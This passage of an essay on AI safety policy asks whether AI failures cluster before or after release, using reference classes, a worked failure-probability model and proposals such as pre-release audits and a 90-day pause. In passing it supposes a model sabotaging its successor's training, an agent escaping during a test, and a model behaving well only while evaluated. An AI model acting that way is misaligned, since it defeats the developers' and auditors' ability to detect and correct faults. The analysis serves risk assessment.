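The two groups still disagree about what happens if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the laboratory would continue to limit its effects, although they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that there are "speed limits" on its progress.

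### When a model leaves development

A certified airliner may fly for decades with only small changes. AI developers revise their models while people are using them and use existing models to help build new ones. A model can therefore be in routine public use and serve as a research tool in development at the same time.

The timing of harm is a poor guide to its cause. Suppose a model used inside a company corrupts the training of its successor without anyone noticing, and the successor kills people two years after its release. Those deaths would count as routine use, but the opportunity to prevent them would have come before release. So even if most deaths occur in routine use, release may not be the best time for safety checks.

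### How much use comes before release

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That is heavy internal use, but public use could still be far greater.

A hypothetical company with 5,000 employees and the same ratio would have agents doing 15,500 workdays of work each day. If a billion people used its models for five minutes a day, public use would total about 10.4 million eight-hour workdays daily, or roughly 670 times as much. Internal use would have to be about 670 times as dangerous per hour to cause half the failures. The Osprey, which had the highest hazard ratio among the older cases, was only 27 times as deadly per hour in development as in routine use.

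However, an hour of internal work can be much more dangerous than an hour of public chat. An agent working for the developer may be able to change training code or reach the company's most sensitive computers. A model helping someone plan dinner has little chance to cause a catastrophe, however badly it behaves. If only one public hour in 10,000 gives a model comparable access, relevant public use falls to about 1,000 workdays of activity per day, and internal use is 15 times as large.

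The answer depends almost entirely on which hours of use count as exposure. Nearly all exposure to scams or bad medical advice comes from public use, while most exposure to sabotage of AI research probably comes from internal use.

Theft doesn't fit either measure. METR notes that someone could steal a trained model even if nobody is using it. Ending internal use removes the risks of that use, but not the risk of theft. Exposure to theft is the length of time the company holds the model, and the hazard depends on how well the company secures it.

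### Whether harm grows with use

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs but not their views on deliberate misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for a whole organisation to change how it works. Misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

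Harm could also grow faster than use. Copies of an AI model can fail together because they share their faults and can receive the same bad instruction at once, while two airliners of the same type seldom crash on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the AI case to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also suggest that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Events like these would add to the harm in routine use.

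Longer tasks have a similar effect inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. One run lasting several days may therefore contain as many chances for failure as thousands of short conversations, so counting runs or users would not measure those chances.

### A failure that ends the series

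The older technologies all survived their accidents, at least for long enough that people could count them. Now suppose that a single AI failure would end the series, leaving no second failure to count and nobody able to apply the lesson. Let the monthly risk be a for m months before release and b for n months after it. The share of the failure probability that falls before release is

[1 − (1 − a)^m] / [1 − (1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n]

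If the risk of failure is 1% a month during six months of internal use and 0.1% a month during the next 24 months of public use, the chance of failure before release is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%. The chance of reaching release safely and failing afterwards is 0.99^6 × (1 − 0.999^24), or 2.2%. About 72% of the total risk therefore comes before release, although internal use takes up only a fifth of the time.

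In the second row of the table, there is ten times as much public use, so each month carries ten separate risks of 0.1%. In the third row, the amount of use is the same as in the second, but every risk is ten times as high. The last column shows how expected failures would divide if the system could fail repeatedly.

| Assumptions | Chance of failure before release | Chance of failure after release | Share before release | Share if failures could repeat |
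|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month, then 0.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 72% | 71% |
| Ten times the public use | 5.9% | 20.1% | 23% | 20% |
| Ten times the public use and ten times the risk | 46.9% | 48.4% | 49% | 20% |

With ten times the public use, the share before release falls from 72% to 23%, but internal use still has a 5.9% chance of causing disaster, which is just as good a reason to act as before. The development share can be small just because the risk after release is even larger.

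When the risks are low, the division hardly changes if only one failure can happen. It does change in the third row, where the system has a nearly even chance of failing before release and most of the risk in public use never leads to a failure. Counts from technologies that kept going after each accident would then put the share before release at 20% instead of 49%.

These figures follow one model from internal use to retirement, but companies keep making new ones. Suppose a company always has one model in internal use, with a risk of 1% a month, and another in heavy public use, with the ten risks of 0.1% a month each. Each new model starts at the higher internal risk. The monthly risks from internal and public use are then about equal, and the share before release rises from 23% to about 50%. If experience with each model makes the next one safer, the share will be lower.

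None of these probabilities is an estimate for a real system. I would put more weight on the comparisons between rows than on any single figure.

### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters have good reason to start with similar past cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, 1993) describes a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish within two and a half years. When Kahneman asked one member how similar teams had fared, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and this team ended up taking eight.

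That comparison worked because the earlier teams had been doing nearly the same job. For AI, it is much less clear what counts as nearly the same job. The development share of deaths is 2% for airliners and 66% for rockets. Research on dangerous pathogens, one of METR's comparisons, has no passengers, but its accidents can harm people outside the research. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, where researchers were studying the virus.

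Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments also support using base rates, the frequencies of past events. But most of the questions were about politics and economics over the next year or so, and forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Their success is weaker evidence that anyone can pick the right precedent for an AI system that does its own research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, criticised loose appeals to precedent in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had come to use the phrase for analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and even the dismissal of ideas that sound strange. Kokotajlo objected that they were treating the original method's good record as support for all of these. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method used.

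The term "outside view" can cover several kinds of evidence about AI failures. "Airliners had a development share of 2%" is a count, "AI will spread like electricity" is an analogy, and "AI accidents have mostly happened after release" extends a trend from a record that probably misses many failures inside companies. Using the same term for all three makes them sound like independent confirmation from an established method, when each has its own weaknesses.

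"AI" is too broad to have one reference class. It is better to choose a comparison for each kind of failure by how the harm would happen, before looking at how deaths in the comparison divide between development and use. Consumer products are a reasonable comparison for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, while laboratories and launch sites are closer to an agent that escapes during a test. A forecaster who separates these cases may well find that most injuries will come in public use but that the worst single risks begin during development.

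### What carries over better than the share

Three other quantities from the older cases tell us more than the development share about how well a technology's makers understood it.

One is the danger of early operation. In the four cases with enough data, accidents were roughly 3 to 10 times as frequent per flight or hour in development as in routine use. The worked example used a ratio of 10. With a ratio of 3 and the same risk in public use, the share before release would fall from 72% to 43%. The range is only a starting point, because an AI model may do quite different work before and after its release.

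The pace of reliability growth is harder to apply to AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The older cases show that a design change can undo some of the progress in reliability, as the new foam on the Shuttle's tank did. A new generation of AI model is a much bigger change than new foam, so several safe years with earlier models may be weaker evidence of a new model's safety than they seem.

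The gap between predicted and actual risk is probably the most useful of the three. It was about fivefold for the Shuttle before the Challenger accident and 4- to 10-fold for early nuclear power. Suppose the AI developer in the worked example had calculated an internal risk of 0.2% a month when the real figure was 1%. It would have expected 34% of the failure probability to come before release, when the actual share was 72%.

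There is already some evidence of a gap between predicted and actual failures in AI, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. OpenAI withdrew a model from staff use because of failures its tests had missed. Developers could measure the gap by predicting how often a model will break a rule in internal work, then comparing the prediction with their monitoring records. This would work better for common, minor failures than for rare, severe ones.

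### What current proposals assume about timing

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They expect rivals to match the most advanced models within months, and would use that time to help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix weak points. Better defences would also help against a stolen or escaped model. But the plan depends on the damage being limited enough to recover from, and on defenders getting those months.

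In a joint statement, the *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* teams agreed that independent auditors should evaluate models during training as well as at the end of it. Both teams also thought that rapid, secret improvements in AI would be dangerous.

In its current procedures, OpenAI assumes that different dangers dominate at different stages. It contains models in isolated environments during research, reviews them before staff use, monitors them closely in internal use, reviews them again before release, and guards against large-scale misuse once they are public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues for an earlier check, which would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as their equivalents in aviation or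 nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Outsiders have begun to get access before release too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to place assessors inside the company. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, could help companies coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). A developer can calculate a model's perplexity during training, long before it has any customers.

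In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal treats internal research as a danger in its own right and assumes that two or three months are enough to find the important faults.

Ninety days may not be long enough to reveal rare faults. By the rule of three, 90 days without a serious incident would still be consistent with one every 30 days at the same level of use. If the developer then used the model ten times as much, there could be an incident every three days. A model that behaved well only while it was under evaluation could get through a much longer delay without an incident. Deliberately trying to provoke failures would be a better use of the 90 days than ordinary operation, and the delay would reduce the risk only if the developer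 fixed the faults it found before using the model to develop its successor.
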